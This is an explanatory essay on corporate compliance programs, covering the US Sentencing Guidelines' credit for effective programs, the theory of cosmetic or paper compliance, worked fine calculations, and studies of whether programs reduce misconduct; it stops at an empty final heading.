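# Cosmetic compliance and the evidence on whether corporate compliance programs reduce misconduct

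## What a compliance program is and what the law gives for it

A corporate compliance program is the set of policies, training, reporting channels, monitoring and discipline that a company uses to keep its people within the law and its own rules. Thousands of US companies have one, partly because the law rewards it. A company whose employees commit a crime may pay a smaller fine, settle on milder terms or avoid charges if it had a program that officials judge effective. This leniency, called *compliance credit*, makes sense only if programs reduce misconduct, but a program may not work. A company can publish a code of conduct, buy an online course and open a telephone line for complaints while its salespeople keep paying bribes. A program that has the expected parts but doesn't change conduct is called *cosmetic compliance* or a *paper program*. Some companies create one deliberately, while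 others set up a program in good faith and let it deteriorate.

In *Reflections on the Impact of the “Seven Elements”*, an essay in ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers, a practicing compliance officer asked whether three decades of compliance programs had lowered the rate of corporate crime, and concluded that the evidence suggested they had not. That evidence is mostly a list of scandals, from Enron to Wells Fargo, which cannot show how many there would have been without the programs. Still, the conclusion went against the writer's professional interest. A similar question now applies to AI developers' safety frameworks, the published rules they use to assess severe risks from their models and decide how to respond.

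### The parts of a program and its three aims

Companies need compliance programs because the interests of governments, companies and employees diverge. A bank might profit from serving a drug cartel, and an employee might earn a bonus from a sale that exposes the employer to prosecution. Regulators cannot watch everything that happens inside a large company, so they give companies reasons to watch themselves. Soltes (2018), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corporate Compliance Programs*, distinguishes three aims of these programs: preventing misconduct, detecting what they fail to prevent, and aligning the company's conduct with the rules that apply to it.

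Prevention starts with hiring. Soltes describes two large investment banks that tested new analysts on their initial training, forbade them to look up answers online, and told them that anyone who failed would only have to retake the test. More than twenty looked up the answers anyway, on company computers, and the banks fired them. Training comes next, on subjects such as bribery, privacy, antitrust and insider trading. Some companies also run an advisory line that employees can call before they make a decision they are unsure about.

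For detection, companies use whistleblower hotlines and software that searches payments, contracts or employee email for signs of a violation. Alignment, the least visible aim, requires policies that fit the laws the business faces and set the consequences for breaking them. Generic policies do not achieve this, and Soltes argues that they also undermine the rest of the program, because the company will neither prevent nor find the violations that matter most in its business.

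A company can be strong on one aim and weak on another because the aims require different tools. A hotline does little to prevent an offense, and training does little to uncover one unless it also teaches employees how to report.

### Why a company answers for its employees' crimes

US federal criminal law generally holds a company liable for offenses its agents commit, under the principle of *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"). The same principle applies in civil law, where an employer pays for harm that employees do in the course of their work. A company can therefore face charges over an act that its directors neither ordered nor knew about. Without some form of relief, a company that looked for crimes among its staff would mostly be collecting evidence against itself.

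In the United States, a good program can affect whether prosecutors bring charges and how heavily a court punishes the company, but it does not remove this liability. Italy went further in 2001 with a law that lets a company avoid charges by proving that it had an effective compliance system before the offense.

The US approach grew out of defense contracting. After corruption scandals in the 1970s and 1980s, in which numerous defense firms defrauded the government, contractors formed the Defense Industry Initiative and agreed to adopt internal policies for preventing and reporting misconduct. According to Soltes, this let contractors keep control of the process and hold off more disruptive regulation, and it relieved regulators of part of the burden of finding violations. Soltes says only that it "purportedly" reduced misconduct.

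In 1991 the US Sentencing Commission, which writes sentencing rules for the federal courts, brought the idea into criminal law. Its Sentencing Guidelines for organizations, which took effect that November, set fines for convicted organizations and reduce them for those with an effective compliance program.

### What counts as an effective program

Under the current text, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), a company must design, implement and enforce its program so that it is "generally effective in preventing and detecting criminal conduct". The offense before the court does not by itself prove that the program fell short. Some such proviso has to be there, since a company comes up for sentencing only after its program has failed to prevent at least one crime. The Commission then lists seven minimum requirements:

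1. Standards and procedures for preventing and detecting crime.
2. A board that understands the program and oversees it, a senior executive with overall responsibility, and someone in daily charge who has adequate resources and direct access to the board.
3. Reasonable efforts to keep people with a history of illegal conduct out of positions of authority.
4. Training and communication suited to each person's role, directors included.
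5. Monitoring and auditing, periodic evaluation of the program itself, and a channel through which employees can report suspected crimes or seek guidance without fear of retaliation.
6. Consistent enforcement, through incentives as well as discipline.
7. A reasonable response once a crime comes to light, including any necessary changes to the program.

The company must also assess its risks periodically and adjust all seven to what it finds. If its salespeople can set their own prices, for instance, it needs safeguards against price-fixing. A small firm may meet the requirements by training its people in informal staff meetings and monitoring them by walking around, but the Commission expects a large firm to devote more formal operations and greater resources to meeting them.

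Compliance officers know the list as the "Seven Elements", although the short version in ACC Docket separates monitoring from reporting and leaves out the screening of managers. The Commission revised the text in 2004, adding the promotion of an ethical culture and more detail on oversight. According to the compliance officer in ACC Docket, most people in that job are middle managers, and very few have the authority that the second requirement describes.

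Nearly every item on the list is something a company has or does, so a visitor could check for it without learning whether anyone behaves differently. The law professor Krawiec argues in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that companies can easily mimic the signs of an effective program.

### One fine, worked through

A short calculation determines the size of the credit at sentencing. The court starts with a base fine, which is the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table that rises with the seriousness of the offense, the company's gain from the offense, and the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Suppose the base fine is $10 million, the table's amount for offense level 28.

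The court then calculates a culpability score, which starts at 5 points for every company. It adds points if senior people were involved (up to 5, depending on the company's size), if the company has a record of similar misconduct, if it violated a court order or if it obstructed justice. It subtracts 3 points for an effective program and up to 5 for self-reporting, cooperation and acceptance of responsibility. The final score determines the minimum and maximum multipliers that the court applies to the base fine.

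At a score of 5 the multipliers are 1.00 and 2.00, so the range runs from $10 million to $20 million. An effective program brings the score down to 2, where the multipliers are 0.40 and 0.80 and the range is $4 million to $8 million. The program has cut both ends by 60 percent. Other combinations follow from the same tables:

| Company with a $10 million base fine | Score | Multipliers | Fine range |
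|---|---|---|---|
| No program, no other adjustment | 5 | 1.00–2.00 | $10–20 million |
| Effective program | 2 | 0.40–0.80 | $4–8 million |
| Effective program, full cooperation, acceptance of responsibility | 0 | 0.05–0.20 | $0.5–2 million |
| No program, but prompt self-report, full cooperation, acceptance of responsibility | 0 | 0.05–0.20 | $0.5–2 million |
| No program, 5,000 or more employees, a senior executive took part | 10 | 2.00–4.00 | $20–40 million |

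Writers on compliance often mention a reduction of up to 95 percent, which corresponds to the lowest multiplier, 0.05. A company at the starting score cannot get there with a compliance program alone. A company with no program can reach the same range by promptly reporting itself, because the Guidelines give more credit in points for self-reporting than for a program.

The tables also show an error in an example that Soltes repeats from the law professor Frank Bowman, in which an effective program lowers the fine range for a company with more than 5,000 employees from $20–40 million to $4–8 million. The program only lowers the score from 10 to 7, where the range is $14–28 million. The rest of the drop has to come from something else, such as self-reporting.

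The final amount can fall outside the range because the court adds any gain that the company has not paid back, and the maximum that Congress set for the offense still caps the fine. Unless Congress intervenes, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) will raise the base amounts for inflation on November 1, 2026, when level 28 will carry $15 million and level 27 will carry $10 million. The current table will still apply to offenses committed between November 2015 and that date.

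### When a company loses the credit

A company with a compliance program still loses the three-point reduction if it learns of an offense and then unreasonably delays reporting it to the authorities. The U.S. Sentencing Commission allows it reasonable time to investigate internally first.

A company also normally loses the credit if a director, an executive or another person with substantial control over it took part in the offense, condoned it or was willfully ignorant of it, meaning they had good reason to look into it and did not. The same rule applies to the head of a unit with 200 or more employees and to the people responsible for the compliance program. The involvement of someone lower down, such as a plant manager or sales manager, creates a presumption that the program was ineffective, which the company can try to rebut. In a company with fewer than 200 employees, a top executive's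 involvement also creates only this presumption.

A company can avoid both the bar based on senior involvement and the presumption if it meets four conditions. The person in daily charge of compliance must report directly to the board or a board committee. The program must have detected the offense before outsiders did or were reasonably likely to. The company must have reported the offense promptly. Nobody with operational responsibility for compliance can have been involved in the offense.

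These rules bear on a weakness that the compliance officer in ACC Docket describes, which is that programs may regulate lower-level employees while executives lead the company into disaster. Withholding the credit when executives are involved keeps a company from citing its well-trained workforce to seek a lighter penalty for a crime its leaders committed, but it doesn't make the program better at stopping those leaders.

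A court must also put a convicted company on probation if it has 50 or more employees and no effective program by the time of sentencing, and the court can make building a program a condition of probation. Courts ordered 530 firms to create programs as part of their sentences from 2002 to 2016, according to Soltes's count of the Commission's data.

### The larger benefit comes before sentencing

Courts apply this calculation to few companies. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations* reports that federal courts sentenced 110 organizations in fiscal year 2025 and that the fine rules governed only 33 percent of those cases, or about 36. The fine tables do not cover environmental crimes, which were the largest group at 37 percent of cases.

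Most of the benefit of a program comes earlier, when prosecutors decide what to do with a case. In a series of memos after 1991, senior Justice Department officials told prosecutors to weigh a company's efforts to prevent the misconduct, and a prosecutor who finds the program effective may decline to charge the company. A middle option is the *deferred prosecution agreement*, in which prosecutors file charges but agree to drop them if the company keeps its promises for a set period. In a non-prosecution agreement, they hold off on filing charges. Leniency can also depend on changing the program, because both kinds of settlement often require companies to promise such changes.

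According to ACC Docket, the Justice Department collected a record $9.8 billion in 2020 through such agreements with companies. Its compliance officer also reports two cases from personal experience in which the department rewarded a program as promised. The low number of sentencings could mean that prosecutors settle most serious cases earlier, but it could also mean that few corporate crimes come to light.

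Prosecutors assess programs using the questions in the Justice Department's "Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs" (the Evaluation guidance), while directors have a separate duty of oversight under Delaware law. The incentive to have a program also extends beyond criminal law. The Environmental Protection Agency, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Securities and Exchange Commission consider a company's program when they set civil fines, and employers cite theirs when defending against harassment claims.

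### What companies spend

Companies have responded by spending money on compliance, though estimates of how much are old and rough. Soltes puts the average multinational's spending on its program at more than $3.5 million a year, based on a 2011 survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. Spending varies widely between companies. Citigroup reported 26,000 compliance staff in 2015 at an average of $60,000 a year, or almost $1.6 billion in pay, more than 400 times the survey's figure.

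Estimates of the total direct cost routinely run to hundreds of billions of dollars, excluding other employees' training hours. At $3.5 million each, about 57,000 companies would be needed to reach $200 billion. The totals must therefore come largely from banks and other closely regulated firms, or include much more than the programs themselves.

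## How credit for programs can reward appearance over prevention

Officials decide on compliance credit after a crime has happened. They can inspect the company's code, training records and hotline, but they can't observe any crimes the program prevented. Krawiec argues that companies can therefore earn leniency with programs that prevent little. She also proposes an explanation for why such programs spread, which doesn't require anyone to have planned the outcome.

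### How the visible parts become the standard

The theory borrows from the economics of incomplete contracts. A contract is incomplete when it leaves some questions open, either because the parties couldn't foresee them or because a court couldn't check the answers. For example, an employer may know how hard someone works but be unable to prove it to a judge. The parties settle the open questions later, each trying to do so in its own favor. Krawiec treats laws on corporate conduct as incomplete contracts and follows them through four phases, which she says overlap in practice.

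First, lawmakers enact a rule with a vague term, such as an "effective" program or "reasonable care". They may leave it vague on purpose, so that a court or an agency has to make the unpopular choices.

In the second phase, companies find out what the rule requires. Few executives read statutes, so they ask lawyers, consultants and personnel managers, who earn more when the legal risk looks large and when the remedy is work that they sell. Krawiec cites a 1992 study in which the sociologist Lauren Edelman and colleagues examined articles about wrongful discharge suits, which fired employees bring against their employers. Personnel journals and lawyers' trade journals exaggerated both the number of suits and how often employees won, while academic law reviews were more measured. The research organization RAND had estimated that jury trials in such cases cost $2.56 per worker per year. Krawiec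 doesn't accuse the advisers of lying, since people tend to interpret ambiguous evidence in the way that suits them. Executives and advisers would both rather interpret discrimination law as requiring a policy and a training course than as limiting whom a company can hire and fire, because the course lets executives run the business as before and gives the advisers something to sell.

Third, conferences, newsletters and memos to clients spread this reading until most companies have much the same measures. Finally, a court has to decide whether one company's measures satisfied the rule. Judges are short of time and expertise, so they often compare the company with others in its industry and tend to accept common measures. Their approval leads more companies to adopt these measures, and a company without them starts to look negligent.

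Krawiec expects two kinds of harm from this process. Companies that profit from misconduct can copy the measures and pay less when they are caught, so the law deters too little. Companies that behave well have to buy the measures too, because some employee will eventually break the law and the company will face harsher treatment without them.

The history of the Sentencing Guidelines fits parts of this account. According to Krawiec, early drafts gave no credit for programs, and business groups, including the Business Roundtable, lobbied hard to add it. People in the compliance industry later nicknamed the result "The Ethics Consultants Full Employment Act of 1991". The lobbying doesn't show that the credit is bad policy. Krawiec also concedes that the Guidelines developed mainly through administrative action, whereas her theory draws mostly on employment law, which courts did more to develop.

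### How a policy and a complaint procedure became a defense

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employment discrimination without defining it. For two decades courts generally held employers automatically responsible for discrimination by their managers, so an internal complaint procedure should have made no legal difference. Articles in personnel and legal journals still recommended one. In *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (1999), Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger reviewed such articles from 1964 to 1989. Krawiec reports that they found recurring claims that a complaint procedure would keep disputes out of court and that judges would reward employers who had one.

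Little evidence supported either claim. The procedures had almost no effect on the number of employees' complaints to outside agencies and courts. Before 1986, employers had raised the procedure as a defense in only 13 discrimination cases. The court showed some willingness to consider it in six of them, but none of the articles cited those six cases. The procedures spread anyway, first among employers sensitive to legal scrutiny, such as federal contractors and universities.

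Courts then began to make the advice true by accepting complaint procedures as a possible defense. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed employees to sue over a hostile work environment, meaning harassment severe or pervasive enough to alter their working conditions even if they keep their job and pay. The bank's procedure had apparently required the employee to complain first to her supervisor, the man she accused. The Court suggested that a better procedure might have helped the bank. Edelman's team found 116 later cases in which an employer raised this defense. In 91 percent of them, the court accepted that a well-designed procedure could protect an employer, and in 36 percent the employer's own procedure did.

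In 1998 the Supreme Court set out a defense for employers in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. It applies when a supervisor harasses an employee without the employer's knowledge and the harassment doesn't involve a firing, demotion or similar decision. The employer escapes liability by proving that it took reasonable care to prevent and promptly correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures it offered. The Court said that a written policy with a complaint procedure was relevant to proving reasonable care but not always necessary, and it didn't say that having one was enough.

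Krawiec collects decisions in which lower courts went further:

- In 2002 a federal appeals court ruled for a Tennessee state agency without a trial, because it had a policy, a complaint procedure that the employee hadn't used, and a two-hour training session (*Idusuyi*).
- In the same year a New York federal court found reasonable care against racial harassment in a code of conduct and an "Open Door Policy" (*Citroner*).
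- In 2000 another appeals court held that the Publix supermarket chain didn't know of harassment that an employee had reported informally to three managers, because its policy named other channels (*Madray*).
- Also in 2000, a third appeals court held that an employer with no policy aimed specifically at sexual harassment could never show reasonable care (*Molnar*).

Under these rulings, an employer needs a policy and may need little else. Employers can often prove the second half of the defense too. In surveys that Krawiec cites, only 2 to 15 percent of people who experienced sexual harassment used the employer's official process. Many of the others feared retaliation or thought nobody would believe them. If a court doesn't ask whether such fears were reasonable, the employer will be able to prove this half of the defense against most victims.

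The decisions are illustrations rather than a sample, and Krawiec admits that she has only partly answered how far such policies reduce liability. Edelman's count is more systematic, but it predates the 1998 rulings. The procedure didn't protect the employer in 64 percent of its cases, so courts were evidently still rejecting many of these defenses. The cases also can't show whether complaint procedures reduce harassment, because researchers can count complaints but not the harassment itself. Internal complaints rose where employers had a procedure, probably because employees felt freer to speak up. The evidence does support the middle part of Krawiec's theory well, that advice with little legal basis became common practice and courts then treated the practice as a defense.

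### What a paper program can be worth

A hypothetical company can gain $7 million from misconduct that has a 50 percent chance of being discovered. If it is discovered, the company faces a fine of $10–20 million without an effective program (midpoint $15 million) or $4–8 million with one (midpoint $6 million), as in the sentencing example. A paper program costs $0.5 million, and in this first version of the example the court accepts it as effective.

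| Amounts in $ million | No program | Paper program |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the misconduct | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Expected fine (50% of the midpoint) | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| Cost of the program | 0 | 0.5 |
| Expected result if the company keeps the gain | −0.5 | +3.5 |
| Expected result if it must repay the gain when caught | −4.0 | 0 |

Without a program, the misconduct loses $0.5 million on average, so a company that cares only about money will avoid it. With the paper program, the same misconduct earns $3.5 million, so the program gives the company a reason to commit it and does nothing to prevent it.

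The result depends heavily on whether the company keeps its gain. If it has to give up the gain when caught, as the Guidelines require, the paper program still improves its position by $4 million, but the misconduct only breaks even.

The company also has to convince the court that its program is genuine. If the company keeps its gain, the misconduct is profitable on average when the chance of convincing the court is above about 22 percent. If it must repay the gain, the misconduct loses money on average unless the court is certain to be convinced.

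The example also assumes that no senior executive approved the crime or was willfully ignorant of it, since either would normally disqualify the company from credit. A company therefore risks losing credit if its leaders set sales targets that employees can meet only by breaking the law, and then avoid learning how employees met them.

The paper program also leaves the chance of discovery at 50 percent, while real monitoring in a serious program might raise it. If it rose to 80 percent, the expected fine with credit would be $4.8 million instead of $3 million. A company that intended to profit from misconduct would prefer the paper program even if both cost the same. The example omits lawsuits, lost customers and lost government contracts, which would make the misconduct less attractive with or without a program.

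### Compliance as insurance

The $0.5 million in the example works like an insurance premium, since it buys a $4.5 million reduction in the expected fine. *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance* (Laufer 1999) described programs this way before Krawiec published her theory. People with insurance have less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Laufer argues that a company will likewise take less care once it has bought just enough compliance to shift liability away from itself.

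The Guidelines treat a company more harshly when top managers took part in the crime, so the company benefits if the blame falls only on lower-level employees. Laufer describes corporate lawyers helping prosecutors build cases against "wayward" employees to limit the company's liability. These employees may well be guilty, and prosecuting them can deter others, but it doesn't remove the cause of the crime if that cause was the targets or bonuses managers set.

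In *Toward a New Model for Securities Law Enforcement*, the law professor Cristie Ford (2005) saw the same danger in the credit that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, gave to companies that had programs or cooperated with its investigators. She argues that the worst offenders can use cooperation to scapegoat individuals, and that standard program features can substitute for evidence of a law-abiding culture. Her example is the energy company Enron. Its conflict-of-interest rules were state of the art and would have passed a checklist review, but its board voted to waive them so that the chief financial officer could profit from deals with the company.

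Krawiec, Laufer and Edelman often describe the same programs but explain the problem differently. Krawiec traces it to the executives and advisers who define an effective program, because they choose a definition that places little burden on management and brings the advisers work. Laufer argues that the protection a program provides can make a company careless, even if the program began in earnest, and that junior staff bear the consequences. In Edelman's account, the problem can arise without greed or carelessness. Employers adopt procedures that look like fair treatment, the procedures become normal, and judges come to interpret the law through what employers normally do. Krawiec takes much of her evidence from Edelman but adds self-interest to the explanation.

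Catching dishonest companies would ease the problem Krawiec describes but would do little about Edelman's, because an employer can sincerely adopt a procedure that doesn't work and a judge can sincerely approve it. The problem Laufer describes would persist even if courts accurately judged programs as they stood when companies adopted them, because the companies become less careful afterward.

### How rarely courts have given the credit

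Courts have almost never given convicted companies credit for their compliance programs, which suggests that paper programs do not easily fool judges. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022), a thirty-year review for the Sentencing Commission, reports that 11 of the 4,946 organizations sentenced in federal courts in fiscal years 1992 to 2021 received the reduction for an effective program.

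About 90 percent of the organizations had no program. If that share holds for the whole group, roughly 500 had some kind of program, and courts gave credit to about 2 percent of those. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because the count includes cases outside the fine rules, where the credit isn't available. But the rate would still have to be about ten times the 2 percent estimate to reach 22 percent, the point at which the misconduct in the example becomes profitable.

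Krawiec had seen an early version of this count, with two reductions between 1994 and 2001, and thought it had little bearing on her theory. Most convicted organizations are small, she wrote, and many cannot afford a program or lose the credit because a senior manager took part in the crime, while large companies usually settle before sentencing. The data for the full thirty years fit her explanation. Grilli and colleagues report that 70 percent of the organizations had fewer than 50 employees, and that 58 percent of those sentenced under the fine rules had their scores raised for involvement in the crime or tolerance of it.

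The count therefore shows that judges do not routinely cut fines for convicted companies with paper programs, but it does not measure how easily companies persuade prosecutors, who decide most of the large cases. The example also applies to prosecutors, since a company that hopes to avoid charges has even more to gain from a convincing program than one that hopes for a lower fine.

Grilli and colleagues draw a more favorable conclusion from the same data, suggesting that lacking an effective program may contribute to prosecution. That may be true, but the data can't establish it. Small firms often have no formal program whether or not they break the law, so a group made up mostly of small firms would lack programs anyway. Prosecutors may also have declined to charge companies that had programs, which would leave mostly companies without them among those prosecuted.

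### Two ways to repair the incentive

Supporters of cooperative regulation accept that companies will help decide what the rules mean and consider this useful. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that some companies write their own rules, monitor themselves and punish their own violations. They also wanted public interest groups to take part in regulation, which would address Krawiec's complaint that nobody speaks for the public while companies and advisers fill the gaps. In a 2001 article, Susan Sturm studied programs against discrimination that Deloitte & Touche, Intel and Home Depot had developed themselves. She concluded that remedies have to fit each workplace, so a detailed rule from a court or agency would work badly.

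Krawiec doesn't dispute what Sturm found at these employers, but she doubts that it applies widely. Three employers that took the trouble to experiment are weak evidence about companies that want only legal protection. Sturm herself warned that lower courts and lawyers might rubber-stamp ineffective procedures, and Krawiec replies that this had already happened.

Ford takes a position between them. She agrees that credit for a program can reward appearance, but she would keep cooperation and add an outside check. Her model is a kind of SEC settlement in which the company pays an independent monitor to oversee its compliance for a period. Ford wants employees and managers to take part in the reform, monitors to be accountable for their methods and results, and the SEC to gather enough information to judge whether the reform worked. Officials would then have a source besides the company's own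 account. But a monitor who only confirms that the program has the expected parts would repeat the mistake of judging it by appearance, at greater cost, and monitors are appointed only after the SEC has brought a case.

The other repair changes what companies get credit for and how much the credit is worth. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, start with the problem that credit is supposed to solve, which is that monitoring can increase a company's expected fines. If the law gave no credit and the fine was always $15 million, monitoring that raised the chance of discovery from 50 to 80 percent would raise the expected fine for each offense from $7.5 million to $12 million. The company would be better off not monitoring unless monitoring also deterred enough offenses.

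Companies often combine two kinds of measures in one program. *Preventive measures*, such as financial controls and careful hiring, make misconduct harder or less rewarding without changing the chance that the authorities find out. *Policing measures*, such as monitoring, investigating and reporting, raise that chance. A company that bears the full cost of its employees' crimes already has a reason to prevent them, since fewer crimes mean fewer fines. But policing can work against the company by exposing crimes to the authorities, so leniency has the most to offer as a reward for policing.

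Arlen and Kraakman would therefore set high penalties and reduce them for companies that monitor, investigate and report, to encourage companies to look for crimes. Even a company that did all three would pay the harm divided by the probability of detection. For a crime that causes $10 million of harm and is detected half the time, that is $20 million, so the expected penalty is $10 million, the same as the harm. In the earlier example, a company that gained $7 million from such a crime would still lose $3.5 million on average, even if its paper program fooled everyone.

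The Guidelines are much more generous. If the $10 million base fine in the example reflects harm of that size, a company with an effective program pays a fine of $4–8 million. With another $10 million to compensate the victims, the midpoint of its total is $16 million, still short of $20 million. Arlen and Kraakman concluded that the Guidelines gave companies poor incentives to monitor, investigate and report, although Krawiec lists them among the supporters of the Guidelines' credit.

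Their formula is hard to apply because nobody knows the probability of detection for most corporate crimes. According to Krawiec, the Sentencing Commission considered a similar formula in the late 1980s and gave it up partly for lack of reliable data on detection. A court that can't calculate the right penalty can still follow the principle by refusing to let the credit reduce the total penalty below the harm.

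In a later article, *Organizational Misconduct*, Krawiec argues that any system that bases liability on compliance programs is likely to fail, because courts and agencies don't know enough about whether the programs work. That goes too far if the system also gives companies credit for reporting their own crimes. A judge may be unable to tell whether a training course changed anyone's behavior, but can usually establish when a company reported a crime and what the government knew at the time. A company can still report minor offenses and hide serious ones, but credit for reporting is harder to earn with paperwork alone, because the company has to find and report a real offense. Only 1.5 percent of the organizations in the thirty-year count received the full five-point reduction, given for reporting the offense before an investigation began, cooperating and accepting responsibility. This may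 be because companies seldom report themselves, or because prosecutors seldom charge those that do.

The narrower form of the theory is more plausible. When officials give credit for the parts of a program, companies have a reason to adopt those parts whether or not they work, and there are documented harassment cases in which courts accepted them. But a program adopted to win leniency can still prevent some misconduct. We can't infer from the incentive to build empty programs how many are empty, and only comparing how companies behave with and without programs can begin to answer that.

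## Whether companies with programs break the law less

In 2003, Krawiec found plenty of research on how many companies had codes of conduct, what the codes contained and what employees thought of them. She found only three large studies that tested whether companies with the measures in the Sentencing Guidelines broke the law less, and none showed that they did. Later research is somewhat more favorable, and a 2021 review concludes that companies with certain kinds of program have modestly fewer violations. But nobody has a reliable count of corporate crime, and most companies choose whether to have a program, so the same figures can often support opposite conclusions.

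### Programs and the official record

The oldest of the three studies, by M. Cash Mathews (1987), covered 485 corporations. Mathews compared the corporations' codes of conduct and enforcement methods with the administrative and civil actions that four federal agencies took against them from 1973 to 1980. According to Krawiec, Mathews found little relationship, except that corporations tended to have more violations if their codes required employees to sign affidavits of compliance or mentioned maintaining the corporation's reputation. Mathews suggested that executives of law-abiding corporations may feel no need to convince others of their good name. Corporations may also have added such clauses because an agency had already caught them breaking the law.

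The study is a reasonable test of codes from the 1970s, but a weak one of today's programs because it covers years before the Sentencing Guidelines set expectations beyond having a code. The number of agency actions also depends on which companies the agencies chose to investigate, and some corporations may have attracted more attention than others for the same conduct.

McKendall and Wagner (1997), in *Motive, Opportunity, Choice, and Corporate Illegality*, studied serious violations of federal environmental law detected at 80 US industrial organizations. Organizations in less profitable industries had more violations. An organization's ethical climate, roughly its members' shared sense of what conduct is acceptable, was linked to violations in combination with other factors, such as its size and how far it decentralized decisions. Because an ethical climate is not a compliance program,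 this study is the least direct of the three on whether companies with programs break the law less.

The most direct test came from Marie McKendall, Beverly DeMarr and Catherine Jones-Rikkers (2002). They followed companies over time and compared each company's program with its violations of workplace-safety law, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces. They measured every element the Guidelines recommended except appointing a particular person to run the program. These elements had no effect on how often companies broke the law. Companies with declining profits had more violations.

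McKendall and her colleagues' one robust finding about programs was that companies with more of the recommended elements had more *willful* and *repeat* violations. Managers are more likely to know about these violations than about other kinds, so the researchers speculated that companies might be using programs to hide managers' involvement or to reduce the company's liability for deliberate violations. Krawiec treats the result as support for the view that programs are largely window dressing.

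Another possible explanation is that a program could change how inspectors classify violations without making the workplace more dangerous. A violation is willful if the employer knew what the law required and disregarded it, or was plainly indifferent to employees' safety. A company that audits its machines and trains its managers creates evidence of what they knew. If an inspector finds a saw without a guard, the violation may look like an oversight if the company never checked the saw, but willful if its own audit had reported the problem. OSHA can record a repeat violation only if it has cited the company before, so companies that it inspects often have more chances to receive one. Even if this explanation is right, a program does little good when managers read an audit and don't fix the hazards it reports.

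### How a better program can produce a worse record

The missing guard is a small example of the *detection effect*, in which recorded violations rise because more are found, not because more are committed. Suppose a company's employees commit 100 violations a year and 10 percent are detected, so 10 are recorded. The company then introduces a serious program. Violations fall to 60, but the hotline and audits now detect 30 percent of them, so 18 are recorded. Misconduct has fallen by 40 percent, but recorded violations have risen by 80 percent.

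| Company | Violations committed | Share found | Violations on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Paper program | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Serious program | 60 | 30% | 18 |
| Program that discourages people from reporting | 100 | 5% | 5 |

Anyone who ranked these companies by their records would put the one that discourages reporting first and the one with the serious program last.

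The number of recorded violations is the number committed multiplied by the share found. If a program triples that share, as in the example, violations have to fall by more than two-thirds before the record improves. If it raises the share only from 10 to 15 percent, they have to fall by more than a third. Programs that prevent well and detect little will look best in this kind of data, although the law gives credit for detection, among other things.

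The size of the detection effect depends on who finds the violations. In the OSHA study, government inspectors recorded them, so a problem reported to a company's hotline would have added to the count only if inspectors learned of it. They could have learned of some, since employees who learn to recognize a hazard can also call OSHA, and inspectors can read a company's audits. But the detection effect is probably smaller there than in records based on companies' own reports, which makes it harder to attribute the lack of any reduction in ordinary violations to better detection.

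Regulators can also distort the record in the opposite direction by paying less attention to companies with programs. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied the Audit Policy of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), under which companies monitor their own compliance with environmental law. They asked whether this self-policing reduced a company's environmental impact and whether regulators became more lenient with companies that did it. Researchers must answer the second question before they can interpret violation counts. If inspectors visit a self-policing factory half as often, its recorded violations could halve even if it pollutes as much as before.

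A simple count of violations also doesn't measure how serious they are, so a late form counts the same as a toxic release. The violations that companies disclosed under the EPA's Audit Policy tended to be minor compared with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. More of them concerned failures to file reports, and fewer concerned emissions. This is some evidence that companies report small offenses to earn leniency and keep quiet about large ones, although self-audits may simply be better at finding missing paperwork than leaks.

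### Which companies adopt programs

Ethical Systems' *A 30-Year Experiment in Ethics and Compliance* calls the Sentencing Guidelines the most compelling ethics-related experiment of modern times. It has been a large public policy experiment, but it had no control group. The Guidelines offered the same credit to organizations throughout the country, and each decided how to respond. Those that adopted programs probably differed from the others to begin with. Because of this *selection effect*, a comparison between the two groups would reflect those initial differences as well as any effect of the programs.

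Comparing companies with and without programs can make useless programs look effective if careful companies are more likely to adopt them. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 50 are careful and commit 2 violations a year each, and 50 are careless and commit 6. If 40 of the careful companies and 10 of the careless ones adopt a program that has no effect, companies with programs average 2.8 violations a year and those without average 5.2. Programs then appear to cut violations by 46 percent.

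Selection can also make useful programs look harmful, because prosecutors and courts often impose them on companies that have been in trouble with the law. If 10 careful companies and 40 careless ones adopt programs that have no effect, the averages switch places, and companies with programs have 86 percent more violations. If the programs prevented a fifth of violations, those companies would still average 4.2, against 2.8 for the others, and a researcher comparing the two groups would conclude that programs increase violations. Mathews's finding about affidavits and reputation clauses could have arisen this way.

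Researchers try to remove these differences by comparing companies of similar size, industry and profitability. The most important difference, whether the people in charge want to obey the law, is harder to measure. Leaders who do tend to adopt a serious program, but they also hire, promote and set sales targets differently. A researcher who can't observe their intentions will credit the program with the effect of all these choices.

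Following the same company over time controls for differences between companies that stay constant, but companies rarely adopt programs at random moments. Unusually bad years tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, so a company that adopts a program after a bad year will probably have fewer violations the next year anyway. New managers may also have arrived, and regulators may be watching more closely.

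A rule that requires a whole class of firms to adopt compliance programs reduces the problem, because the timing of adoption no longer depends on each firm's situation. The Australian state of New South Wales required law practices that had incorporated as companies to have "appropriate management systems" for meeting their professional obligations, and to assess those systems themselves. Complaints against these practices fell by a large, statistically significant amount. But practices that rated their systems as more developed did no better than those that gave themselves lower ratings.

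These results are among the most encouraging and most puzzling in the literature. Complaints come from outside the firm, so its managers cannot easily adjust the figures, although clients can complain only about what they notice. Perhaps having to examine how they worked led lawyers to correct obvious faults, and further systems added little. Or perhaps the ratings were too unreliable to distinguish good systems from bad ones, which would be a warning about any study in which companies grade their own programs. Firms may also have incorporated for reasons related to how well they were run.

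### What employees and managers report

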